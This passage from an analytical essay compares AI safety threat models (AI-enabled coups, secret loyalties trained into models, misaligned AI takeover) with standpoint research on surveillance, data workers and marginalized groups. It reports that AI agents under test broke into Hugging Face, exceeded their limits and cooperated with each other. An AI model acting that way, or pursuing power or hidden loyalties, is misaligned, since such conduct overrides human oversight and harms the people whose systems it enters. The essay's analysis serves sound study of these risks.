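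Some tools have spread in this way. British officials in Bengal began using fingerprints in the nineteenth century, partly to hold Indians to contracts and to prevent pension fraud, and Scotland Yard opened its fingerprint bureau in 1901. The United States began photographing and fingerprinting foreign visitors in 2004, and two decades later its airport security officers were scanning the faces of Americans taking domestic flights. Mobile Fortify spread to citizens much faster, because an agent doesn't know whether someone is a citizen until after the scan.

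But the protections may differ even where the tool is the same. Face scans spread from foreign visitors at the border to American travelers, who have more power, at the security checkpoint. The Americans can decline the scan, whereas the foreign visitors generally could not.

Other tools never reached the general public. In the 1990s and 2000s, several American states took fingerprints from people who applied for food stamps. New York and Texas later dropped the requirement, and neither extended it to people claiming tax deductions. Courts began ordering ankle monitors for offenders in the 1980s, and the practice has since spread to immigrants awaiting a hearing, but not to ordinary citizens. The early-warning claim also doesn't hold for some tools that did reach the public. The US National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, covered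 a large part of the population from the start, so nobody could have foreseen it by watching how officials treated the poor.

These examples don't show how often the warning is right, because people remember the tools that spread. Suppose governments had tried 100 surveillance tools, 40 of them first on marginalized groups and 60 first on other people, and a quarter of each kind later spread. Ten tools would then have spread from marginalized groups to other people, providing plenty of examples for the warning, even though starting with marginalized groups made a tool no more likely to spread. Testing the claim would require a list of tools made as governments introduced them, including the dull ones and those later abandoned, and a record of what happened to each, but no such list seems to exist.

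A warning that prevents harm can also look like a false alarm. Another Dutch system, SyRI, combined government records to find possible benefit fraud, and officials used it only in poor neighborhoods. Residents, a trade union and civil rights groups challenged it, and a court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020. It didn't spread, perhaps because people objected in time.

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. Early use on marginalized groups shows how a tool works when the people it is used on can't easily object, and what mistakes its users tolerate. This is useful to anyone who expects AI to leave most people unable to object easily. It doesn't show that the tool will be used on most people. The woman in Oregon has a grievance whether or not the app is ever used on anyone else.

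### Two questions about control

Researchers in the two programs mostly ask different questions about the same technology. Safety researchers ask when a state could control everyone without many people's help, so they have to forecast what AI and robots will be able to do and estimate how few loyal people a ruler would then need. Standpoint researchers ask who already has no effective way to appeal, which they can investigate now by finding out how long it takes to correct a wrong match or how many claimants win when they object.

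The answers can change independently. When ICE doubled its staff, immigrants found it harder to avoid or resist enforcement, but the government came to depend on more human agents. A state could also automate its army while its courts kept treating benefit claimants fairly, at least for a time. A researcher who followed only one question could be badly wrong about the other.

The topics of the two programs converge more clearly here than they do on gradual disempowerment. Research that starts from the standpoint of immigrants or benefit claimants leads directly to the study of surveillance and state control, without any forecast about AI. It leads less directly to the question of whether soldiers will still be able to refuse orders, because someone who has never seen an official refuse an order on her behalf has little reason to think of refusal as a protection she might lose.

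The mechanisms partly overlap. In both accounts, a state becomes more dangerous when it can act against people without needing the agreement of anyone who might refuse. Safety researchers expect AI to remove the need for that agreement, while the immigration and welfare cases show states getting it easily, by hiring willing people or by keeping officials ignorant of the reasons for what they do. In the Trinity College Dublin release, Birhane urges computer-vision researchers, a group the safety argument tends to overlook, to use their right to conscientious objection and cancel surveillance projects. Their refusal matters to the safety argument because a ruler who needs fewer police still needs engineers, unless AI comes to do their work too.

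The priorities remain far apart. A safety researcher who fears permanent rule by a few people will care most about armies and national police, and may see a faulty benefits model as minor. A parent whom the tax authority has wrongly accused of fraud will rank these concerns the other way around. They could still agree on some protections, such as a rule that a named official must be able to see the reasons for a decision and refuse to carry it out. This rule would have helped the Dutch parents, and it would preserve some of the human ability to refuse orders that safety researchers fear losing, though it would do little in a state whose officials had no wish to refuse.

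## What does each program study that the other leaves out?

Several of the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers have never happened, so standpoint researchers, who start from people's lives, are likely to miss them or study them late. Standpoint researchers study harms that are already happening, but many of these look too small or local to interest people who work on structural risk.

### AI-enabled coups

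*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could allow a small group to seize a government, even in an established democracy. According to its summary, the most likely plotters are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

Davidson and colleagues, like Kulveit and colleagues, start from the fact that rulers depend on soldiers and officials. Even dictators do, as Davidson and colleagues point out in the forum version of *AI-enabled coups*. AI could weaken this dependence in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to favor her, and other people might use it for years without noticing. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and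 hack better than anyone else, until they were strong enough to take over.

Most of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose would spread control over AI among more people. They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several other parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier tampered with its product, the others' systems would presumably still work as intended.

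Harding's advice could have led researchers to part of this, since she sends them to study people at the center, where all the likely plotters are. In August 1973, for example, the Chilean navy arrested sailors who had warned left-wing politicians that their officers were planning a coup, which came on September 11. The sailors had low rank, but they could find out about the plan because officers can hardly prepare a fleet for a coup without the crews noticing. A researcher who started from the sailors' lives would ask whose cooperation a coup needs, as Davidson and colleagues do. She might also notice that replacing a crew with AI systems would remove people who could warn everyone else, as well as people who could refuse orders.

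She would still need technical forecasting for the rest. A sailor can't overhear a loyalty hidden in software, and only technical work can show whether an auditor could find it. History doesn't help much either. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups. The case for worrying about them therefore depends heavily on predictions about what AI will be able to do and how far ahead one developer might get.

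Hadshar wrote that article for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, and it also surveys the wider subject. She treats power grabs, including coups, as one route to extreme power concentration. She says it could also happen if a company or country became so rich that it could influence or bypass existing institutions, or if most people lost the ability to understand what is happening and organize in their own interests. She worries most about combinations of these, because someone who gets rich can buy political influence, and people who don't understand what is happening can't easily object.

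Hadshar opens with facts that a standpoint researcher might also have chosen. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. She calls this a problem in its own right. She then turns to the future, partly because many people already work on concentrated power in general, while only a few dozen work on the danger that AI will make it extreme. Her count may be accurate by that definition, but it presumably leaves out the Nairobi moderators and their lawyers, who have spent years suing Meta. In her map, she sorts power by how people get it, and a standpoint researcher would also want to sort it by who is subject to it.

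### Takeover by AI and permanent rule

Starting from marginalized lives is even less likely to lead to the idea of takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with what people want. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sets out the usual argument. AI systems become better than people at many things, and people use them throughout the economy and the armed forces. Some of these systems pursue goals, and since money and influence help with almost any goal, they have a reason to acquire both. Developers don't yet know how to ensure that a system's goals include human wellbeing, so a system that gained power might use it badly. Bales doubts parts of this argument and guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility deserves study.

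Many marginalized people know what it is like to live under a power that disregards their interests. Their knowledge could help someone imagine life after an AI takeover, but it can't show whether training will give an AI system goals that disregard human interests.

An incident from July 2026 shows how investigators learn about such risks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

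Hugging Face could learn from its own experience that somebody had attacked it, but not how or why the agents had worked together. Investigators had to study the agents' behavior and reasoning to learn that. The incident was far from a takeover, but the agents went beyond their limits and cooperated with one another, and the takeover argument depends on AI systems being able to do both.

Coups and takeovers may also be connected. A reader commenting on another forum copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting a coup with AI would make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI, and they couldn't easily use people to control it.

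Either event would be worse if nobody could reverse it. Hadshar expects people who gained extreme power through AI to use that power to secure their position, so the harm could last a very long time. Some dictatorships have ended soon after the dictator died, as Franco's did in Spain after 1975. AI systems that kept enforcing a dead ruler's wishes might prevent this.

A person can't easily judge from a single lifetime how permanent a regime is. Suppose a regime has a 2 percent chance of ending each year. Someone who lives under it for 60 years has about a 30 percent chance of never seeing it end (0.98^60). If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, that figure would rise to 94 percent, and at 0.01 percent it would be just over 99 percent. Life under the last two regimes would feel much the same, although one would last 1,000 years on average and the other 10,000. That difference matters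 enormously to researchers who care about the very long run, but someone living under either regime would mainly want to know how to get out.

### Harms to queer people

Queer in AI is a grassroots organization that began in 2017, when queer researchers who felt isolated at the NeurIPS conference arranged to meet for coffee. Its organizers draw directly on standpoint theory. *Rebuilding Trust* (Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, 2021) cites Harding and calls for developers to design AI with the people it affects, from a feminist standpoint.

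Many of the harms described in standpoint-driven research on gender come from systems that recognize only two genders. A nonbinary person who has to fill in a form with two gender options must misdescribe themselves, and software that guesses gender from a photograph misclassifies them without their input. Models built on the assumption that there are only two genders then reinforce it.

The text that models learn from has similar gaps. Ashwin and colleagues cite a March 2021 count of English Wikipedia that found over 15 million uses of "he" but about 4,500 of "xe", a pronoun some nonbinary people use. Most of the uses of "xe" referred to a company. They also cite evidence that the filters developers use to clean training text are especially likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation. A model trained on the remaining text may make queer content harder to find in a search, or flag it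 as suspect. Both findings date from 2021 or earlier, and developers may have changed their filters since.

Ashwin and colleagues explain why collecting more data about queer people, a fairness researcher's obvious remedy, could make matters worse. Where a government persecutes gay people, the police could use a dataset that includes them to decide whom to arrest. Removing names gives only partial protection, because a zip code, gender and date of birth are probably enough to single out 87 percent of Americans, according to a study they cite. They would prefer systems that collect nothing by default and let people choose what to provide.

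They also think that some systems shouldn't be built at all. In 2018, researchers at Stanford tried to show that a neural network could detect people's sexual orientation from photographs more accurately than humans could. Ashwin and colleagues reply that sexuality is fluid and involves inner experience, so no system can detect it, and inviting queer people to help design one wouldn't change that. This claim is stronger than they need. Software might guess better than chance from hairstyles or how people pose, without detecting anything about their inner experience.

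Their better argument is that a powerful institution could use such a system against people whether or not it worked. In a town of 10,000 where 5 percent of residents are gay, a system that classified 80 percent of both gay and straight people correctly would label 400 of the 500 gay residents as gay, along with 1,900 of the 9,500 straight ones. If the police acted on the results, more than four-fifths of the people they targeted would be straight.

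Structural-risk researchers rarely discuss any of this. Misgendering people doesn't make a coup more likely, and a harm to a small share of the population would barely change a measure of humanity's total influence. But Ashwin and colleagues also care about who controls AI. They doubt that adding queer people to design teams would give users much say over what companies do with the software, so they also recommend user-owned cooperatives. They want outside groups, funded independently of the companies they monitor, to check AI systems continually. Auditors looking for secret loyalties in AI systems would need the same independence.

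### Gas turbines near Memphis

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began running gas turbines to power a data center in an industrial part of south Memphis, Tennessee, near mostly Black neighborhoods. According to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*, it relied on an exemption that let it run them for 364 days without first applying for a permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center said nearby residents already faced a cancer risk four times the national average, which helps explain why they objected to another source of pollution. The turbines can't explain that figure, since cancers usually take years to develop and the area already had factories and a gas-fired power plant. The company said it would install equipment to reduce emissions, and that it had brought hundreds of jobs and millions of dollars in local taxes. It later removed 20 turbines and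 obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*.

The current lawsuit concerns a second data center, Colossus 2, whose power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the state's environmental regulator told xAI it needed no air permits because the plant's trailer-mounted turbines were temporary and mobile. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) sued in April 2026. Its complaint counted at least 27 turbines, and the number has since reached 69. REVOLT's *NAACP considers suing AI companies over environmental harm to Black communities* cites the NAACP's lawyers as saying that the plant is about half a mile from homes and a mile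 from an elementary school.

The NAACP estimates in its complaint that each year the plant could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The court has made no finding on these allegations (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026).

In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department join but ruled that it couldn't end a citizens' lawsuit by itself. On October 30 she denied xAI's own request for dismissal and rejected its argument that the turbines counted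 as mobile.

Neither ruling settled whether the company had broken the law. After the second, the NAACP was still waiting to hear whether the court would grant an order against the company that would apply while the case continues. Mississippi's regulator says the ruling doesn't bind it because it isn't a party to the case (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). By November 30 the federal government had asked the court to let it appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026). The company says it will remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 as it moves to a permanent plant (TecnoAndroid, *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, 2026). If no court stops the turbines sooner, residents will have lived near some of them for almost two years by then.

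Safety researchers study data centers too, largely because the computing power inside helps them predict what AI will be able to do. They have much less reason to ask about the air nearby. Yet a researcher who started from a parent's worry about her child's lungs would soon have come to power concentration, because the Southaven case was an early test of whether courts can restrain an AI company that the government wants to protect. The federal government claimed that it could end the lawsuit against the company, citing military needs. In a scenario that Hadshar invented, fear of China brings US officials and AI executives together, and a later proposal to limit the leading company "dies quietly". The Southaven case doesn't show that this will happen, since the judge turned the government down.

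The two programs would still lead to different remedies. Derrick Johnson, the NAACP's president, said in December 2026 that the organization might sue at least three more companies, but he also supports building AI infrastructure to keep America competitive, REVOLT reports. Better pollution controls, or a site far from any homes, would address much of the NAACP's complaint but do nothing to prevent a coup or a takeover.

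### Does a takeover threaten everyone alike?

People who worry about AI takeover often say it would spare nobody. They compare it to an all-out nuclear war, in which money wouldn't help much, and see little point in asking which groups it would hurt most. Critics reply that powerful technologies usually first harm the people with the least protection, and that advanced AI is unlikely to be an exception.

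Who is right depends on what a takeover does to people. Bales distinguishes *domination*, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people, from *incapacitation*, in which people lose the ability to get food and shelter and build good lives, and *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilization goes. He treats extinction separately. If a takeover killed everyone, no group would be protected.

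Incapacitation would affect people much less evenly. When supplies run short, people with savings, land or a capable government can hold out longer, while someone who depends on a ventilator or a weekly benefit payment may have only hours or days. Disenfranchisement would be uneven in the opposite direction, because a minister or the head of an AI company has far more influence to lose than a benefit claimant. Bales says that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. Powerful people also have particular reason to fear coups. Hadshar thinks most of them would gain from preventing extreme power concentration, since they might otherwise lose out to rivals.

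People also differ in how well they can protect themselves against smaller incidents before any takeover. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken into its systems, but a rural clinic might never find out that the same intruders were in its patient records.

Even if everyone faced the same chance of death, not everyone would have agreed to it. Suppose building some AI system carries a 1 percent chance of killing everybody. The developers chose to take that risk, and they and their shareholders expect large profits. A farmer in Malawi faces the same 1 percent but has no say in the decision and perhaps little to gain from it. A standpoint researcher can ask who decides how much risk is acceptable on other people's behalf without having to predict a takeover herself.

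### People who don't exist yet

Many safety researchers worry about extinction and permanent regimes partly for the sake of people who haven't been born. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral aims, largely because so many people could live in it. Future people can't vote, sue or strike, and nobody alive needs their labor. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, today's institutions have no implicit alignment with future people and very little explicit alignment, so future people are in a weaker position than the benefit claimant.

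It doesn't follow that a researcher can start from the lives of future people. Harding's method depends on listening, and future people can't describe their situation or correct someone who gets it wrong. They also haven't had a chance to reflect and struggle together, so they have no standpoint in the sense standpoint theorists intend. Their powerlessness may give them a moral claim on the living, but it isn't evidence of what they would notice.

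Standpoint theorists and longtermists could each respond to this, although both responses here are reconstructions. A standpoint theorist could start from people who live with decisions made before they were born. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in the Marshall Islands in 1958, and some islanders born since then still can't safely live on their families' land. To the officials who approved the tests, these islanders were future people. A researcher could ask the islanders what the officials overlooked and which later attempts to repair the damage helped.

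Listening to affected people would tell researchers something about permanent regimes, because people would be alive to suffer under them. It would tell them less about extinction, which would leave nobody to live with the damage. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing is bad for people who could have lived, and listening to living people won't settle that question.

A longtermist could reply that future people will almost certainly want food, safety and some control over their lives. Where their wishes are harder to guess, people alive now can avoid irreversible decisions and leave the choice to them. This is a good argument against letting anyone lock in a regime, even someone whose values seem excellent today.

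The reply is less helpful when future people's interests conflict with those of the living, or with one another's. Anyone can claim to speak for people who can't contradict them, and some critics go further and charge that longtermism serves elites. Strong objectivity would require longtermists to examine who speaks for future people, and which future people they have in mind. If a regime became permanent in 2040, who was born at the bottom afterward would depend a good deal on who was at the bottom in 2040. So even someone who cared only about the far future would have a reason to study who is at the bottom now.

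## What do marginalized people say about AI risk when they are asked?

Much of the argument so far depends on imagining what a researcher would ask if she started from a marginalized person's life. A more direct check is to ask marginalized people themselves. If starting from their lives leads researchers to study disempowerment, lost labor leverage and surveillance, they should bring up some of these subjects, though probably in other words. Few studies have asked them in a way that could show this.

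### A survey of American attitudes

The best-known survey grew out of research by Oliver Haimson, who studies technology at the University of Michigan, on how transgender people understood augmented reality. According to The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI*, participants kept bringing up their doubts about AI unprompted. In *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, Haimson (2025) describes the larger survey that followed, in which he and his colleagues combined a nationally representative sample of Americans with extra participants who were transgender, nonbinary, disabled or members of racial minorities.

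The University of Michigan School of Information's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the whole survey of 742 people as nationally representative, even though it included extra recruitment. That recruitment was sensible, because a representative sample of that size would include only a handful of nonbinary people.

The researchers asked participants how positively they felt about AI, whether it would make their lives or jobs better, and whether they planned to use it. Nonbinary people gave the most negative answers. Transgender people were more negative than people who aren't transgender, disabled people more than nondisabled people, and women more than men. But Black participants were more positive than white ones, which Haimson calls surprising, given how much evidence there is of racial bias in AI.

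"Negative" here means negative relative to other groups. Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025) gives averages on a seven-point scale of 3.84 for nonbinary people, 4.12 for transgender people, 4.96 for women and 5.32 for men. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, its midpoint is 4, so nonbinary and transgender people were close to neutral on average, while women and men were mildly positive. An average near the midpoint could also result from a mix of strongly positive and strongly negative views.

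None of the questions was about danger. They resemble AIAS-4, a published scale. According to *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, its four items cover AI's effect on life and work, its future use and its value for humanity. An earlier version had a fifth item, which *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)* describes as a milder version of the statement that AI will destroy humankind, but AIAS-4 has no similar item. A woman who expects AI to help her at work but fears that the police will use it to find her brother could truthfully give high scores on questions like these.

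The answers also don't show people's reasons. Thumbwind writes that respondents expressed concern about face recognition and health care, but the University of Michigan School of Information presents these only as harms that *may* explain the distrust. Haimson's recommendation that people be able to opt out of AI at work or at the doctor's without a penalty comes closest to one of the three agendas. It resembles the ability to refuse, which mattered so much for the Nairobi moderators, but the participants didn't propose it.

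### Hopes, and people who disagree

Haimson suggests that Black participants' answers may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful openness to technology, and he doesn't think they show that AI works well for them. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) calls race an inconsistent predictor of how people respond to AI, and cites a 2023 survey in which Black respondents were less likely to choose an AI system over a human provider. That result could be consistent with the answers Haimson discusses, since someone can expect AI to improve her life and still prefer a human doctor.

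Brookings' *Beyond the blank slate* reports on a survey of Black women in which 94 percent were impressed by AI's capabilities, 53 percent were anxious about its future use, and 73 percent wanted to use it in their jobs. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 47 percent were both impressed and anxious (94 + 53 − 100), and at least 26 percent were anxious but wanted to use AI at work (73 + 53 − 100). A scale from negative to positive might place many of these women in the middle, alongside people with no strong feelings.

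Some marginalized people are hopeful about AI because other people have served them badly. Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington of Google Research held workshops with 18 Black adults about AI in health care and found them cautiously optimistic, for instance about getting a second opinion. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice about health and relationships, and its title suggests that some do because they have no one else to ask.

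These hopes complicate the theory of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI replacing people in institutions that now serve human interests fairly well. But a patient whose doctors have dismissed her pain for years has benefited little from human care, and she may reasonably welcome a replacement. A researcher who started from her experience might ask why the clinic hadn't offered the AI sooner. The researcher might equally ask whether the clinic would still have any reason to listen to her once it no longer needed doctors, which is close to the safety argument.

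*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) studies queer artists in the United States who reject generative AI, although they were more comfortable with its use for support work. It notes that avoiding AI may have shaped their attitudes as well as resulted from them. The complaint in the title is about consent and ownership. It also relates to labor leverage, since an artist's style is part of what she can withhold, but an artist could object just as strongly to the use of drawings she never meant to sell.

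### Questions that data workers chose

A questionnaire limits people to subjects that researchers have thought of. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers write the questions themselves, so the project comes closer to Harding's proposal that research start from marginalized lives. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which is based on the 100 questions about working conditions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880.

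Twenty-five data workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany, took part as researchers between 2023 and 2025. Each person or small group chose a question about their workplace and interviewed or surveyed their co-workers. They received training, an adviser and €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours of work, the same rate as an entry-level academic researcher in Germany. They produced 21 works, including podcasts, comics and documentaries.

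The topics included wage theft, job insecurity, the psychological toll of the work, the exploitation of migrants, and violence against women. Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated Meta's content for Sama in Nairobi, interviewed migrant women there and examined how their dependence on work visas made them more vulnerable. She learned that some dismissed migrants were stranded with debts and expiring visas, and she and the organizers helped set up a fund that got 11 women home. A worker in that position can't easily refuse anything, so Ranta had identified a central part of the labor leverage problem without relying on any forecast about AI.

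Three moderators in Germany adapted Marx's questionnaire to their own jobs and used it to interview colleagues for a podcast. One of their complaints was that their trade union had given them no legal protection. This complaint is a useful correction for anyone in either program who assumes that unionized workers have support.

Miceli and colleagues don't list surveillance as a subject, although fear of being identified affected how people took part. The German moderators used pseudonyms and distorted voices, and recorded in German because their accents in English might have given them away. Miceli and colleagues don't list the general loss of human influence either. If anything, they object to the usual emphasis on how AI disrupts employment, because it distracts from the people whose labor produces AI. They cite a 2019 estimate that data work takes up about 80 percent of the hours spent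 on AI development. The estimate is old, but if it was right, AI companies depended heavily on these workers, many of whom were still badly paid.

Workers on the Data Workers' Inquiry website also describe a problem that fits none of the three agendas. In "AI impersonation", a person mimics a model's behavior to cover for a system that has failed. Customers think a machine did the job and don't know about the person who did it. This is nearly the reverse of what safety researchers fear, but it could mislead them too. If they measured AI's share of economic output by adding up services sold as automated, they would count some human labor as AI.

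The organizers' choice of participants partly explains these results. They recruited only data workers who were already involved in organizing, and asked them to study their workplaces. Such a group was likely to address bargaining power and unlikely to investigate military coups. The project is therefore fairly weak evidence both for convergence on labor and against convergence on disempowerment.

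Even so, the participants disagreed. One supported free-market policies and criticized socialism, which was awkward for the organizers, who had based the project on Marx's work. Some moderators in Kenya thought of themselves as tech workers, while those in Germany insisted that they were data workers. A group of labelers on gig platforms wanted to be distinguished from moderators, who they thought had better protections. Ranta had joined with three co-workers, but they split up over differing interests and some internal conflict.

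### Evidence from more countries

Ten countries is unusually wide coverage for this subject. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* focuses on surveys from North America and Europe, particularly the United States and Britain, and warns against generalizing from them because attitudes vary by region. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues critically examined such surveys, using their own pilot in six countries and a review of 44 papers.

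Surveying more countries would help, but it wouldn't by itself show what marginalized people think. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, surveys people in many countries about AI in its Global Dialogues. An average for India or Nigeria combines software engineers with farm laborers, and an online survey will reach far more of the engineers. To use such data to learn what marginalized people think, researchers would have to break the answers down by income, caste, disability or legal status within each country, with enough people in each group to make meaningful comparisons.

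### Can a standpoint theorist set the answers aside?

Haimson's participants presumably answered his questions alone and in a few minutes, without the shared reflection that a standpoint requires, so their answers are evidence only of their perspectives. A standpoint theorist could fairly say that no survey of this kind can reveal a standpoint.

But this reply applies to every answer. If Black participants' optimism doesn't count because they hadn't reflected on AI together, then neither does nonbinary participants' pessimism. Someone who used the reply only against the optimists would make the theory untestable, because she could conclude that any marginalized group that didn't worry about AI hadn't achieved its standpoint yet.

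In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, the philosophers Tilton and Toole accept that marginalized people, like anyone else, can absorb an oppressive ideology and be wrong about their own situation. But they urge caution in making that judgment, because dismissing a marginalized person who questions a progressive consensus shields the consensus from criticism that may be legitimate. The same caution seems warranted when judging optimism about AI among Black Americans.

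The theory stays testable if researchers decide who has a standpoint before they find out what those people believe. They could, for example, go by how long someone has belonged to a group that studies its own situation. The data workers would probably qualify, including the one who liked free markets.

Harding has a better reason to give surveys little weight, since she looks to marginalized lives for questions rather than answers. On her view, whether most disabled people think AI will improve their work matters less than what they would want somebody to find out. This reply works well against Haimson's survey, but a standpoint theorist can't use it against the Data Workers' Inquiry, where the participants chose the questions.

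### The dispute over deference

If marginalized people often notice what others miss, perhaps everyone else should accept what they say about AI. Tilton and Toole call this *deference*, which means recognizing that someone is better placed to judge a question and adopting her judgment as your own.

In one example, a nonbinary person says it is harmful to put mermaids and aliens on the signs for all-gender bathrooms. The philosophers Pearlman and Williams argue that someone who isn't nonbinary should accept this even if she hears no reasons for it, because the speaker has more relevant expertise. Their argument has some merit, since listeners often give marginalized people less credit than they deserve, and some evidence about what an experience is like may be available only to people who have had it.

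Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, traces the case for deference to a stronger idea, that there are inescapable limits on what members of dominant groups can know about other people's oppression. She derives this idea from two claims that some standpoint theorists make, that only marginalized people can achieve the corresponding standpoint and that people without it will miss important things. Tilton rejects the first claim. She thinks that men can achieve feminist standpoints if they make the effort, and that people who say they can't understand are often excusing their own ignorance.

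Tilton and Toole add that deference makes people worse at thinking. Someone who accepts that the mermaid signs are harmful without knowing why can't explain the harm to a skeptical colleague and won't recognize a similar problem elsewhere. Similarly, an engineer who removed a feature because a transgender tester objected, but never understood the objection, might build the same fault into the next product. Deference also leaves marginalized people, who already have plenty to deal with, doing everyone's thinking about oppression.

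Tilton and Toole think deferring to marginalized people is different from deferring to climate scientists, because a layperson could in principle learn climate science and check what the scientists say. They recommend that others include marginalized people in the inquiry and give their testimony special weight on subjects where marginalization is relevant. If marginalized people say something surprising, that's a reason to find out why they think so.

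Tilton and Toole describe a different objection from the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who argues that deference amplifies the marginalized people who are already present, and that those tend to be the most advantaged members of their group. He calls this *elite capture*. A journalist once offered him a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black, but he is a philosophy professor, so her readers would have heard from a Black man with far more education and security than most.

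Samples in AI research have the same weakness. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), on how image generators depict transgender and nonbinary people, includes a survey of 35 people. All of them had some familiarity with AI, 30 were white, and 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia. A developer who deferred to them would be relying on a well-placed minority of the world's transgender people.

The Data Workers' Inquiry is a harder case for Táíwò's argument. Its participants were also unrepresentative, but it favored workers with organizing experience partly because they would know how to handle the risks. Those workers are also the most likely to have achieved a standpoint. If achieving a standpoint takes collective struggle, the people who have one will always be unusual within their group, so a researcher can't require participants to have a standpoint and also be typical of their group.

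Miceli and colleagues say they defer to the workers on decisions about the inquiry. Participants controlled how anonymous they were and which risks they ran, which seems right, since their jobs were at stake. Deferring on those decisions doesn't commit anyone to believing whatever a participant concludes about AI. A general rule of deference would be hard to follow anyway, because participants disagree. The free-market data worker and the other participants can't all be right about economics, and deferring to Haimson's Black and nonbinary participants would give a policymaker conflicting guidance.

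Inclusion is the better policy for questions about AI risk, many of which concern things nobody has experienced. But someone still decides whom to include. Salim Wagner, one of the Inquiry's organizers, concedes in *Rethinking the inquiry* that careful reflection on method can't erase the difference in power between academics and the workers they recruit.

### A better test

A study designed to test convergence would begin with open questions, before anyone mentioned a particular risk. Researchers would ask people what they hope AI will do, what worries them about it, and why they think that would happen. The last question matters because two people can name the same harm but blame different causes. Coders who didn't know which group an answer came from would then sort the answers into disempowerment, labor leverage, surveillance and everything else.

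The study would also need better-off participants of similar age and education, because a worry that both groups share equally is not evidence that starting from marginalized lives makes a difference. Suppose 30 of 100 benefit claimants say they fear that institutions will stop needing people. If 28 of 100 better-off participants say the same, the claimants' social position has made no visible difference. If only 10 do, it probably has, because a gap that large would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size.

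Recruiting online would be cheap, but the participants' attitudes might not be representative. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared participants from Prolific, a recruitment platform, with a nationally representative sample. The two groups' attitudes to AI differed substantially, even though the Prolific group closely matched the census on age and sex. Researchers could instead find some participants through clinics, benefit offices and unions, and record who declined.

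To test the achievement thesis as well, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to discussion groups for several months, then ask everyone the same questions again. The groups would choose their own subjects, and the facilitators would have varied politics and wouldn't mention the three agendas. If group members moved toward structural explanations more than the other participants did, the result would support both the thesis and the claim of convergence. If they instead wanted more AI in their clinics, or cared mainly about unpaid wages, it would count against convergence. A few months of discussion is much less than the struggle Harding had in mind, so standpoint theorists would have to say before the study began whether they would accept the result.

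## Does agreement between the two programs count as evidence?

If standpoint researchers and AI safety researchers both fear that institutions will neglect people they don't need, the fear may seem better founded than if only one group held it. How much better depends on whether the second group got the idea from the first and whether its method could have led to a different answer.

### One witness or two

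Suppose two researchers use separate evidence to test the hypothesis that governments treat people worse once they no longer need those people's work. Each researcher's method is three times as likely to support the hypothesis if it is true as if it is false. Someone who started out undecided would give the hypothesis a 75 percent chance after one favorable result and a 90 percent chance after two, because two favorable results together favor it by 9 to 1 (3 × 3).

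Multiplying the figures is correct only if the results are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the hypothesis was true couldn't use one researcher's result to better predict the other's. If the second researcher copied the first, she was bound to agree, so the odds stay at 3 to 1.

Real cases usually fall between full independence and copying. Suppose each method supports a true hypothesis 75 percent of the time and a false one 25 percent of the time, and there is an even chance that the second researcher copied the first. Their agreement then favors the hypothesis by 4.2 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 if they certainly worked independently and 3 to 1 if the second certainly copied. An even chance of copying therefore removes most of the benefit of having a second result.

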